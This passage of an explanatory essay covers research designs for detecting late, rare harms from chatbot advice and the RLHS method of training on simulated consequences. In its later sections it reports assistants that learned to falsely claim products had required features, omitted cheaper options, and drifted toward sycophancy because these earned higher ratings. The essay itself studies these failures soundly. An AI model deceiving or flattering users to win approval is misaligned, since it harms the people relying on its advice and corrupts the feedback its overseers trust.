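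Random assignment should give firmer answers, but the main results adjust for how long people talked, which weakens that advantage. After this adjustment, both voice versions were associated with slightly less loneliness than text. But voice users also talked for longer, so the assigned version affected how much time people spent. Comparing people who spent equal time can bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed.

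Suppose that voice doesn't affect loneliness but adds two minutes to everyone's daily use, and that lonely people talk two minutes longer than others whichever version they have.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Not lonely | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Lonely | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

If, among people who talk for six minutes, every text user were lonely and no voice user were, voice would appear to relieve loneliness even if it had no effect. The real study also adjusted for loneliness at the start, so any such error should be much smaller, but the differences it found were small too. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier.

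### Who can see both the conversation and the outcome

Developers hold most of the logs but seldom see what happens to the user afterwards, as in the bromide case. Li and colleagues point out that even a complete conversation history doesn't show how the user interpreted each answer, who else gave them advice, or what was going on in their life.

Anthropic had an interest in what its search found, because a low rate of severe cases is good for its business. It also owns the product, the logs and the models that did the grading. The paper includes results that are awkward for the company, such as the rise during 2025 and the high ratings for distorting conversations, which makes it less likely that Anthropic simply played the problem down. The grading instructions are also public, so another company could run the same search on its own users' conversations. But outside researchers can't recheck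 Anthropic's count without access to the conversations.

Users can donate their chat histories directly to researchers, without going through the developer. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a study of people who became delusional while using chatbots, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) collected 390,447 messages from 19 people, or about 20,000 each. Many of the donors came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. Software removed names and other identifying details before the analysis.

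A language model classified 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then found that they could predict a user's next delusional message better from both sides' recent messages than from the user's alone, which fits the idea that each side was reinforcing the other. The chatbots' influence on users outlasted the users' influence on chatbots, but by this measure it still halved within about one more user message. These results cover only the next few messages of a conversation, so they don't show how long a belief lasts.

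The order of events doesn't prove cause either. If someone becomes manic over an evening, their later messages will be more delusional than their earlier ones. The chatbot's replies may echo the early signs, and so predict what comes next without causing it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out hidden causes like this. An experiment could rule them out, but they considered it unethical because it would mean deliberately varying how a chatbot responds to people with delusions.

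The 19 histories also cannot show how common the problem is. Nearly all the donors had experienced the outcome the researchers wanted to study, so the researchers cannot calculate a relative risk. Users whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion had little reason to join a support group, and donors may also have deleted the conversations that embarrassed them most. The main advantage of donation is that the researchers know who the donors are, so they can ask a donor who talked about quitting a job or stopping a medicine whether they did it and what happened next.

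## Study designs that could detect rare and late effects

Donated chat histories let researchers ask a user what happened next, but they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. To detect a late effect, researchers need a comparison group and must keep observing both groups long after the conversation. If the effect is also rare, both groups must be very large. Researchers have tried some suitable designs on chatbots. Others come from medicine, economics and social media companies and have only been proposed for chatbots.

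### Trials, field studies and simulated users

Mitchell and colleagues want computer scientists who work on language to combine three methods that researchers already use to study chatbots over time.

| Method | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Random assignment isolates the effect of one behaviour, such as flattery, and researchers can pair the logs with tested questionnaires | People drop out or act differently because they know someone is recording them, and most trials last only weeks |
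| Field study | It captures ordinary use by many kinds of people | It can't separate the chatbot's effect from other events, and companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Researchers can test dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it | Long simulations become unrealistic, the invented users can be stereotypes, and risks absent from the model's training data won't appear |

Researchers could combine several methods to study whether conversations with a flattering chatbot drive people away from their families. A field study could show how often such conversations occur, as Anthropic's search did. Researchers could then have a language model play users through a hundred conversations with more and less flattering chatbots, including some too risky to try on people, and test the milder chatbots on volunteers. The simulation would help them choose what to test, but it would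 be weak evidence of harm. In the simulated lifetimes of financial advice, a computer could calculate a saver's wealth from wages and investment returns, but it has no similar way to calculate how a brother would react to an angry message.

The programme would detect some late harms better than others. The longest trial that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted 12 weeks. Most of the measures they discuss are questionnaires about things such as loneliness and values, or models that estimate the same things from what users write. These might detect a growing estrangement but, like the British trial's questionnaires, would miss the woman who stopped paying into her pension. Researchers would have to track participants' finances for years to find a case like hers.

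### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdout group consists of randomly chosen users whom a company keeps on an older version of a system. For example, a company with a new chatbot that asks more questions before giving financial advice could keep 1% of its users on the old version and move everyone else to the new one. It could then compare the two groups' savings and debts after one year and again after three. Because the company chose the holdout group at random, a difference would probably be due to the new version.

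*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about long-term experiments. In one example, Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and Facebook was showing them about 0.4% more content. After two years they were less active than other users, so stopping the experiment at one month would have led to the wrong conclusion.

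Most of the experts think such reversals are rare. They cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But two months is not long, and companies tend to stop experiments with very bad early results, so nobody learns how those would have ended. The platforms were also measuring business outcomes, such as how many people came back each day, and by that standard a chatbot that made its users dependent would be a success.

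A holdout also compares only two versions of the chatbot. If both wrongly tell people that home insurance normally covers flooding, the two groups will be harmed equally and the comparison won't detect the harm.

Companies often ignore data from the first days or weeks of an experiment because people react to novelty. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that this is awkward with chatbots because users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. After a month, the group using the new model may be asking different questions from the group using the old one. The experiment can still measure the overall long-run effect, but it can't reliably compare how the two models answer the same question. Users may also have stopped asking about things the old model did badly, so an improvement will not show until they try again.

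A staggered release is a temporary holdout. The company divides users at random into two groups, gives one the new version in January and the other in July, and compares them in between. This works for harms that appear within six months. A harm that takes three years would appear when both groups had the new version, and the only sign of it would be that the January group's problems began six months earlier. Staggering is most useful for releasing a correction. A company that suspects its chatbot of harmful flattery can hardly assign people to receive more of it, but if it can't deliver the fix to everyone at once, it can choose at random who gets it first.

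Sigerson and colleagues describe holdouts from services such as social networks, video and search. They mention chatbots only to say that a similar problem may exist there. AI companies may well keep their own holdout groups without publishing the results.

### Encouraging people at random

Researchers usually can't force people to use a chatbot or forbid them from using one. They can encourage a randomly chosen half of the participants to use one and then compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they followed the suggestion.

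*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Among patients who booked an appointment online with one of 117 doctors, a computer randomly selected which ones received a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it before the visit. The chatbot tended to warn about medicines, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

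The doctors then prescribed less and tested more. Patients with the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, compared with an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test. These are the effects of the offer. Since patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link, the effect of using it must have been larger:

effect of use = effect of the offer / increase in use = 4.6 / 0.171 = 27 percentage points

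The division is valid only if the offer changes how many people use the chatbot and affects the outcome in no other way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which applies the same method to customer service workers at Alibaba, states both conditions. The first condition clearly held in Sichuan. The second is harder to check, because the hospital's message might have prompted some patients to prepare for their visit without opening the chatbot. The estimate of the chatbot's effect would then include the effect of that preparation, multiplied by almost six. The result also applies only to people who use a chatbot when offered one, who in this case were more often young, male and employed.

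Chen and colleagues looked at the same patients' visits again three to six months later. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared, but visits by patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. They call this evidence suggestive because the result was only marginally significant. Even so, few other studies have measured what people did months after a brief exposure to a chatbot.

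The same design could test the effect of discouraging chatbot use. An employer might email a random half of its staff, suggesting that they ring the pension scheme's helpline instead of asking a chatbot before they change their contributions. Staff would be free to ignore the suggestion. If the email reduced chatbot use and fewer people left the scheme in that half than in the other, part of the reason might be that they had avoided a chatbot's advice. But the helpline would also have advised them, so the experiment would compare the two sources of advice and could not show the effect of the chatbot alone.

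### Following people through records

The Sichuan study also shows the value of checking records instead of asking people what they did. The hospital had a record of every completed visit, but only 13% of visits produced a survey response. Among respondents, 84.5% of patients with access to the chatbot intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. Yet the records show that both groups bought their medicines and completed their tests at similar rates. With the survey alone, Chen and colleagues might have concluded that the chatbot made patients less likely to follow their doctor's advice.

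Records of pension contributions, loan arrears, prescriptions or employment would allow similar checks on other kinds of advice. A pension provider would know within a month that the woman had stopped paying in, decades before she felt the loss. Records also cover people who have forgotten the conversation or never connected it with the harm.

Official records have limits, though. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the hospital's data can't show whether they recovered faster, went somewhere else or saw less need for a follow-up. No official record exists for a friendship that ended or a holiday that a retired person was too cautious to take, so researchers will still need questionnaires to study those.

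### Checking outcomes the chatbot could not affect

When researchers can't randomize, they can check for confounding by measuring an outcome that the chatbot could not plausibly change, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. They have used this method to study flu vaccines and found that vaccinated older Americans died less often than unvaccinated ones even before flu season began. The vaccine could not have caused that difference, so the two groups must have differed in health from the start.

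Suppose people who ask a chatbot about money fall behind on their loans 30% more often over the next two years than people who don't. To check whether insecure jobs explain the difference, a researcher could compare how many people in each group lost their jobs because their whole workplace closed. If such losses were also 30% more common among the chatbot users, they probably worked in less secure jobs, which would explain much of the trouble with the loans. If the losses were equally common in both groups, insecure jobs would be a less likely explanation.

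Such a test can reveal confounding but can't rule it out. For example, a gambling habit might lead someone both to ask a chatbot for financial advice and to miss loan payments, but it wouldn't cause a factory to close, so a test based on factory closures would miss it. The unaffected outcome has to share the hidden cause the researcher is worried about, so testing several different outcomes is better than testing one.

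The check is also useful in experiments, where a difference in an outcome the chatbot could not affect suggests faulty assignment or uneven dropout. Chen and colleagues used outcomes from before their experiment. They had randomly chosen some doctors to be in a group whose patients would never get the link, and they compared prescribing and testing in both groups of doctors over the preceding weeks, when the chatbot could not have influenced anyone. The trends were similar in both groups.

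### Borrowing from drug safety

Trials of new medicines are usually too small to reveal very rare side effects, so regulators also collect reports from doctors and patients after a medicine goes on sale. Similar systems for AI are still proposals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for one and describes the American system for vaccines, which two federal health agencies run. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected drug reactions, to mental health harms related to AI. It also proposes secure conversation logs that investigators could consult afterwards, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

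A useful report would give the date, the model version, the advice, what the person did and what happened, with the transcript if the user agreed. An analyst could then look for combinations of these details that appear more often than expected. Drug regulators commonly use the proportional reporting ratio for this, which is the share of one drug's reports that mention a given problem, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

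| | Reports mentioning a stopped medicine | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| All other versions | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 4, which would justify looking at how version A talks about medicines. It doesn't mean version A quadruples the risk, because a newspaper story about one patient could produce the same figures by prompting others to report.

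Incident reports can't give a rate of harm either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines how many conversations about suicide or self-harm each year involve a chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. Most of the incident reports it finds concern actual self-harm or the resulting lawsuits, or describe in general how chatbots tend to respond. They don't show how many such conversations took place or how many went well.

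Drug regulators have an advantage because doctors know what their patients take and sales figures show how many people take each drug. With a chatbot, often only the user and the company have a record of the advice, so a reporting system would suit striking injuries that appear soon afterwards. The doctors in Seattle, who had a poisoned patient, a strange blood test and a story about ChatGPT, would surely have had something to report, but the man whose flood cover depended on a two-year-old answer might not.

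Relatives can report some of the harms that users miss. People with a delusion may not recognise it, but those who live with them often will. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm linked with chatbots, 90 of them from family members, friends or partners. Like the people who donated their chat histories, the respondents chose to come forward, so their accounts can't show how common such cases are.

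### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Because a company about to release a chatbot won't wait thirty years for pension data, it might use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the later one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates using two datasets.

1. In older data, find people whose early measurements and late outcome are both known, and estimate how the first predict the second.
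2. Run a new experiment and record only the early measurements.
3. Use the relationship from the older data to predict each participant's late outcome.
4. Compare the average prediction in the two arms of the experiment.

Let S be the early measurements, X what the researcher knew about a person beforehand, and Y the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average Y in the older data among people with the same S and X:

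index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimated late effect is the average index in the new chatbot's arm minus the average index in the other arm. If the relationship is a simple linear one, this amounts to multiplying each early effect by its weight and adding the results. Suppose that in the older data, each extra pound a month that people saved at six months went with £45 more wealth after five years, and each pound of card debt went with £2 less. If the new chatbot reduces monthly saving by £4 and raises card debt by £30, the predicted effect is

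(-4 × 45) + (30 × -2) = -£240

Three assumptions have to hold.

- **Nothing else explains the early differences between the arms.** Random assignment takes care of this.
- **The whole late effect passes through the early measurements.** This is called surrogacy. It would fail for the man with the wrong idea about flood insurance, whose finances had not changed at six months.
- **The early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data.** Savings habits from a period of low interest rates might not predict wealth in a period of high ones.

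Surrogacy can also fail when an unmeasured factor affects both the early and the late outcome. A careful person may save more this year and also be richer in five years because they avoid fraud. A chatbot that got everyone to save more would not make them careful, so the index would overstate its benefit. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one attempt to correct for such factors.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to estimate how early employment relates to later employment. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) uses the same programme to predict employment in the ninth year.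 Extending the average effect from the first eight years gave an estimate outside the plausible range, while a surrogate index came closer.

That was a favourable case, because early employment resembles later employment and the four sites ran the same kind of programme. According to Sigerson and colleagues, it is often hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself. They also report that various methods without random assignment gave biased estimates of the long-term effects of advertising on Pandora, the music service, and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Neither paper applies a surrogate index to chatbots.

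### When users like the wrong answer

User satisfaction is the early measurement that AI companies can collect most easily, but it would be a poor choice for predicting later harm. Athey and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from advertising. When ads are informative, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait ad gets clicks without making anyone want the product, so a forecast based on data from informative ads will greatly overestimate its sales.

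Flattery could do the same to satisfaction. Suppose that, with older chatbots, users who rated their advice one point higher were 3 points better off a year later on a 100-point measure of how their relationships were going. They liked the advice because it was good. A company then tests a version that tells people they were right in their quarrels, and satisfaction rises by half a point. The surrogate index predicts a gain of

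0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points

But the extra satisfaction came from flattery, which doesn't improve anyone's relationships. If flattery also makes people less willing to apologise, and the true effect is therefore a loss of 2 points, the effect estimated from the index has the wrong sign. Anyone using the index to choose between the chatbots would pick the worse one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this kind of result the surrogate paradox.

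A randomized experiment would correctly measure the rise in satisfaction, and a larger sample would measure it more precisely, but neither would keep the company from misinterpreting the rise. There is some evidence for this danger, since Anthropic found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs.

More measurements would help. For example, the company could also ask users after a month whether they had spoken to the person they had quarrelled with. It would still have to guard against improving the measurement without improving the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day 7, but that may no longer predict activity on day 60.

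Athey and colleagues prove that when a researcher has only early results from the experiment and late results from elsewhere, those data can't show whether the assumptions behind a surrogate index hold. To detect errors, researchers have to run at least a few experiments to the end and compare the predictions with what happened. For chatbots, the first surrogate index for a ten-year harm would therefore need a ten-year experiment before anyone had good reason to trust it.

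### How many people a study needs

Rearranged, the formula behind the British trial's detection limit gives the sample needed for a smaller rise. With p₀ and p₁ again as the rates in the comparison group and the other group, and the same 80% power and 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2.8² × [p₀(1 - p₀) + p₁(1 - p₁)] / (p₁ - p₀)²

people. To detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, this is

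7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.002² = 80,600

or about 161,000 people in total. The difference is squared, so a tenth of the effect requires roughly a hundred times the sample.

A trial that compares all users can dilute an effect, because most users never ask a question whose answer could hurt them. Suppose only one in ten asks whether to stop a medicine, and the new version of the chatbot raises the rate of harm among them from 2.0% to 2.2%. If the other nine-tenths have the same 2.0% rate in both groups, the rate among all users rises only from 2.00% to 2.02%. Detecting that difference would take about 7.7 million people in each group.

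| Situation | Rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks the question | 2.0% and 2.2% | 80,600 |
| Half the comparison group gets the same advice elsewhere | 2.1% and 2.2% | 330,000 |
| 17.1% of people take up an offer | 2.000% and 2.034% | 2.65 million |
| One user in ten asks the question | 2.00% and 2.02% | 7.7 million |

Recruiting only people who ask the question brings the number back down to 80,600 per group. A company could randomly assign which version answers only after software recognises the question. It would have to screen about 1.6 million users to find the 161,000 it needs to follow, but that is a small fraction of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

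The company would need to pick out the askers before assigning versions, because otherwise the version might affect who asked. A warmer chatbot could draw more questions from anxious people, and then the askers in the two groups would no longer be alike.

A holdout can be smaller still when millions of users have the new version and the company can observe the outcome for all of them. Nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the holdout group, so about 38,400 people in it who ask the question would be enough.

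### People who drop out because of the harm

The calculations above assume everyone stays in the study. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, completed a first survey, and 439 of them (37.1%) completed a second about a year later. At that rate, a study that needed 80,600 people in each group at the end would have to start with about 217,000 in each.

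Dropout shrinks the sample, but it is a bigger problem when the people who were harmed are the ones who leave. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 people each, and a harm affects 50 people in the comparison group and 100 in the chatbot group. The 50 extra people harmed by the chatbot are too ill, ashamed or angry to return for the follow-up, while 70% of everyone else returns. The comparison group then has 35 harmed people out of 700, or 5.0%, and the chatbot group has 35 out of 665, or 5.3%. The study finds almost no difference, even though the chatbot doubled the number of people harmed. The only clue is that 70% of the comparison group returned and 66.5% of the chatbot group did, a gap that many researchers would call minor.

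*Living with AI Companions* uses a standard statistical correction that models which participants return for follow-up. Such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who don't return, whose later outcomes are unknown. In Sichuan, patients with the chatbot answered the survey for 11% of visits, compared with 13.5% for those without it, so Chen and colleagues treat the survey results with caution. Records such as pension data are a better remedy because they include people who don't respond to the researchers.

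### Models that disappear and chatbots that everyone uses

A company may replace a model several times before a three-year follow-up ends. Keeping the old model running for the holdout group costs money, and would be hard to defend once the company knew that it gave worse medical advice. If the company updates both groups, the final difference reflects a series of changes. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and suggest treating the outcome as the result of a sequence of versions.

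Assigning people to a chatbot behaviour instead of a particular model would help. For example, one group's chatbot might always ask about a user's finances before discussing a pension, while the other group's would not. Researchers could keep that difference through every model update. They would learn about the value of asking first, a practice likely to outlast any particular model, although its effect might change as the models do.

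People in a comparison group who lose access to one chatbot will often ask another. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults report using AI every day. If half of the comparison group gets the same advice elsewhere, the measured effect halves and the study needs about four times as many participants, as in the table. Chen and colleagues chose a largely rural population partly because few people there used AI, but doctors still guessed that 16% of the patients who never received the link had used an AI tool before their visit.

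People assigned to a comparison group without a chatbot may use one anyway. Researchers can ask participants what else they use, or compare two kinds of chatbot answer instead of a chatbot with no chatbot. They should not drop people from the comparison group for using another chatbot, because those who seek one out may be more worried or curious than the rest, and dropping them could make the groups less comparable.

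### Testing many outcomes

Nobody knows in advance which part of life a chatbot will damage, so it is tempting to measure everything. If a chatbot has no effect at all and a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 - 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A simple correction for testing 20 outcomes is to divide the 5% significance level by 20 and test each outcome at 0.25%. Detecting the rise from 2.0% to 2.2% would then take about 153,000 people in each group instead of 80,600. Li and colleagues argue that identifying harm requires specifying an adverse outcome. A researcher who names one main outcome before the study begins can keep the smaller sample and treat the other 19 as leads for a second study.

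### Privacy and consent

These designs work best when someone can link a person's conversations to their bank account, medical file or job history, but many people would not want any company or university to know that much about them. A trusted records office could do the matching. The AI company would send it each person's coded identity and group, without the conversations, and the office would return only the totals for each group, so neither would see both a person's conversations and their records.

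Mitchell and colleagues also suggest local differential privacy, in which software adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. The noise protects each person's privacy and averages out over a large group. But it also makes rare effects harder to detect, so the study needs an even larger sample.

Dynamic consent lets people change what they share as a study goes on. Someone who agreed at 30 to share their spending may feel differently after a divorce. A study that runs for ten years should probably offer this choice, but it can bring back the problem of dropout. If a conversation with a chatbot contributed to the divorce and the person withdraws permission, the study loses a case it was designed to detect.

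## Training an assistant on simulated consequences

It may take ten years to show that a chatbot's advice harmed people, but developers have to decide within weeks which answers to reward in training. In ordinary RLHF, a rater scores an answer before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS* that raters see simulated consequences before they score the answer. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, produced shopping assistants that misled customers much less often, though advice about a pension or a marriage would be a much harder test.

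### How an early rating rewards false hope

A rater who scores an answer straight away has to guess how well the advice will work, and the answer itself influences that guess. A shopper who hears that a cheap television has everything she wants will probably give the assistant a high score. Training on these scores makes such answers more common, whether or not they are true.

Let x be the user's question, y the assistant's answer, d the user's decision and o the outcome of that decision. R is the rating, and E is again an average, here over many conversations. Each kind of training tries to make a different average as large as possible:

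- ordinary RLHF: E[R(x, y)]
- hindsight simulation: E[R(x, y, d, o)]

In ordinary RLHF, the rater has to imagine what the user will decide and how it will turn out, while hindsight simulation shows the rater a simulated decision and outcome. The assistant can still earn a higher rating by leading the user to a better decision, but raising the user's hopes no longer improves the rating if the outcome disappoints.

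In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. The assistant's information lists option A with 8K at $1,860, option B with no stated resolution at $1,010, and option C with 8K at $1,438. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer chose it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

Suppose B turns out to have only 4K. At the sale, the customer might give the assistant 5 out of 5 for finding her an 8K television at $1,010, but only 4 for the honest answer, which costs her $428 more. After a week of use, she would give 1 for the false claim and 5 for the honest answer. These ratings are invented, but they show how the incentive changes. If the assistant makes the false claim in a share q of such conversations, its average rating is

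4 + q at the sale, and 5 - 4q after use.

Training on ratings from the sale pushes q towards 1, and training on ratings after use pushes it towards 0.

### The training, step by step

Liang and colleagues trained two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes.

1. The assistant answers a simulated customer who has one fixed requirement and three products to choose from.
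2. The customer reasons about the conversation, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The larger model generates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K.
4. The customer compares this shop with a second one, knowing how both visits turned out, and picks the better service.
5. A training algorithm uses 10,000 of these comparisons to make the assistant more likely to give the kind of answer that won.

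The outcome in step 3 has to depend on what the customer bought, not on what the assistant claimed. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. A false claim about option B's screen can then still persuade the customer to buy it, but it won't affect how good the screen is in the simulated outcome.

Neither this method nor the ordinary RLHF it was compared with used human ratings during training. To check the simulated customer, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The model agreed with the majority's preferred shop in all ten and took the same action as participants 95% of the time. Agreement in all ten is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority 90% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in three.

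A 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* argued against simply delaying human feedback. A delay would replace the simulation with real outcomes, but the developer would have to wait for them, and people would experience the consequences of bad advice.

### Why a flawed simulation can still help

If the simulator gets the outcome wrong 20% of the time, at random, the false claim in the television example would earn an average rating of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, and the honest answer would earn 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The honest answer would average a higher rating as long as the simulator was wrong less than half the time, so random errors below that rate slow training without favoring false claims.

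Errors that are always in the same direction are more dangerous. If the simulator wrongly assumes that every large television has 8K, training will favour an assistant that recommends them. The assistant can't change the simulator's error, but it can steer customers towards the products the simulator overrates.

The problem is worst when the same model gives the advice and simulates the result. A model that has wrongly learned that home insurance covers flooding would tell the man he is covered, then simulate a flood in which his insurer pays for everything, so the rater would give the advice full marks.

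The paper's theorem deals with how far ahead the rater can see. Suppose that a person's life in each period is worth between r_min and r_max, and that each period counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If the rater sees N periods after the conversation, whatever comes later can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max - r_min) / (1 - γ)

This shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a rater who sees far enough ahead will choose almost as if they had seen everything. The proof assumes that the bigger the difference between outcomes, the more reliably raters choose the better one. It doesn't account for an inaccurate simulator, so the paper's claim that the AI's own simulations can replace real outcomes rests on the argument about independence and on the experiments.

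The theorem is less useful for slow harms than it seems. If each month is worth between 0 and 1 point and γ is 0.99, a whole life is worth at most 100 points. A rater who sees three months could miss up to 96 of them, and one who sees ten years could miss up to 30. A rater who sees 40 years would miss less than 1, but partly because the distant future hardly counts. At that discount rate, the £20,700 missing from the woman's pension after 32 years would count about as much as £440 today. A higher γ would give her old age more weight, but the simulation would then have to run for longer.

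### What happened in the shops

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing online courses. Each option had a price and eight features. They scored each outcome by what they call true utility, which was -1 if the chosen option lacked the feature the customer required and 0 if the customer chose nothing. Otherwise, it was the lowest price among options with that feature divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

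The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from -1 to 1. PPO trains a separate model to predict the ratings and then trains the assistant on those predictions, while DPO trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

| Algorithm | What the rater saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| PPO | An outcome from Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
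| PPO | An outcome from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| DPO | An outcome from Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of -0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Hindsight raised the average to 0.18, still far below 1, and the much smaller simulator did nearly as well as the large one. In the restaurant and course tasks, ordinary RLHF also raised satisfaction while lowering true utility, and hindsight improved true utility.

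Training on shopping alone carried over to other tests. Average accuracy on a group of tests for made-up information was 0.50 with hindsight, 0.43 with ordinary RLHF and 0.44 with neither. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller, with the score falling from 0.685 for the untrained model to 0.667 (lower is better). Training an assistant to be honest about products may therefore do little to stop it from agreeing with a user who wants to blame their brother for a quarrel.

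In the human study, 200 Americans recruited through Prolific each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on simulated outcomes. They chose questions from a short list, read answers the model had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

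| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The ratings collected before the outcome were almost identical. A company that collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest assistant, though its ratings would have been almost as high if it had chosen that one.

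The study took about five minutes per person, and the purchases were imaginary. The researchers gave each participant a single requirement, so the outcome was easy to judge. By contrast, people who ask whether to leave a job seldom know in advance what would count as success.

Liang and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. The closest follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is by members of the same group, so it is not an independent replication, and it examines the fault in RLHF, not the remedy. *Machine Bullshit* used the same trained models and checked what the assistant claimed about the cheapest product. When the assistant had no information on the required feature, it said the product had the feature in 21% of cases before training on immediate ratings and 85% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing,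 it made the same claim in 12% of cases before training and 68% afterwards. The researchers' tests suggest that the model could still tell what was true but had largely stopped reporting it.

### The cheaper dishwasher that nobody mentioned

Hindsight training can also teach an assistant to leave things out. In a failure case from the *RLHS* paper, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770 respectively. The assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it.

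The dishwasher buyer paid $180 too much, but the simulated outcome would give her no reason to complain, because the dishwasher has adjustable racks. The simulation showed the rater what happened after the purchase but nothing about the other products. The would-be bookkeeper who never hears about the free evening course is in the same position. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything about all the options, which brought satisfaction closer to true utility. For real advice, a developer could simulate the outcomes of several different decisions, but that would require more simulation and create more chances for error.

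People who buy nothing pose a similar problem. In the human study, they received no further information, so they could not give an assistant a lower rating for talking them out of a good purchase. A medical or financial chatbot trained this way might become too cautious without its ratings falling.

### Training on what real users did later

Some companies have trained chatbots on real behaviour instead of simulated outcomes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later.

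In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the ordinary one. However, it scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and too much of this training produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers used the later outcome only to choose a signal, and still trained the assistant on an immediate reaction. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model.

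Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) came closer to training on a late outcome in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 things real users did after a reply, from agreeing with it to coming back days later, and used those predictions to choose between possible replies.

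In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by predictions of whether users would return raised the expected return rate less than half as much as using a combination of 26 signals. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the combination's gain, but it is likely to encourage sycophancy. When the chatbot aimed for agreement, users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in distress signals to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

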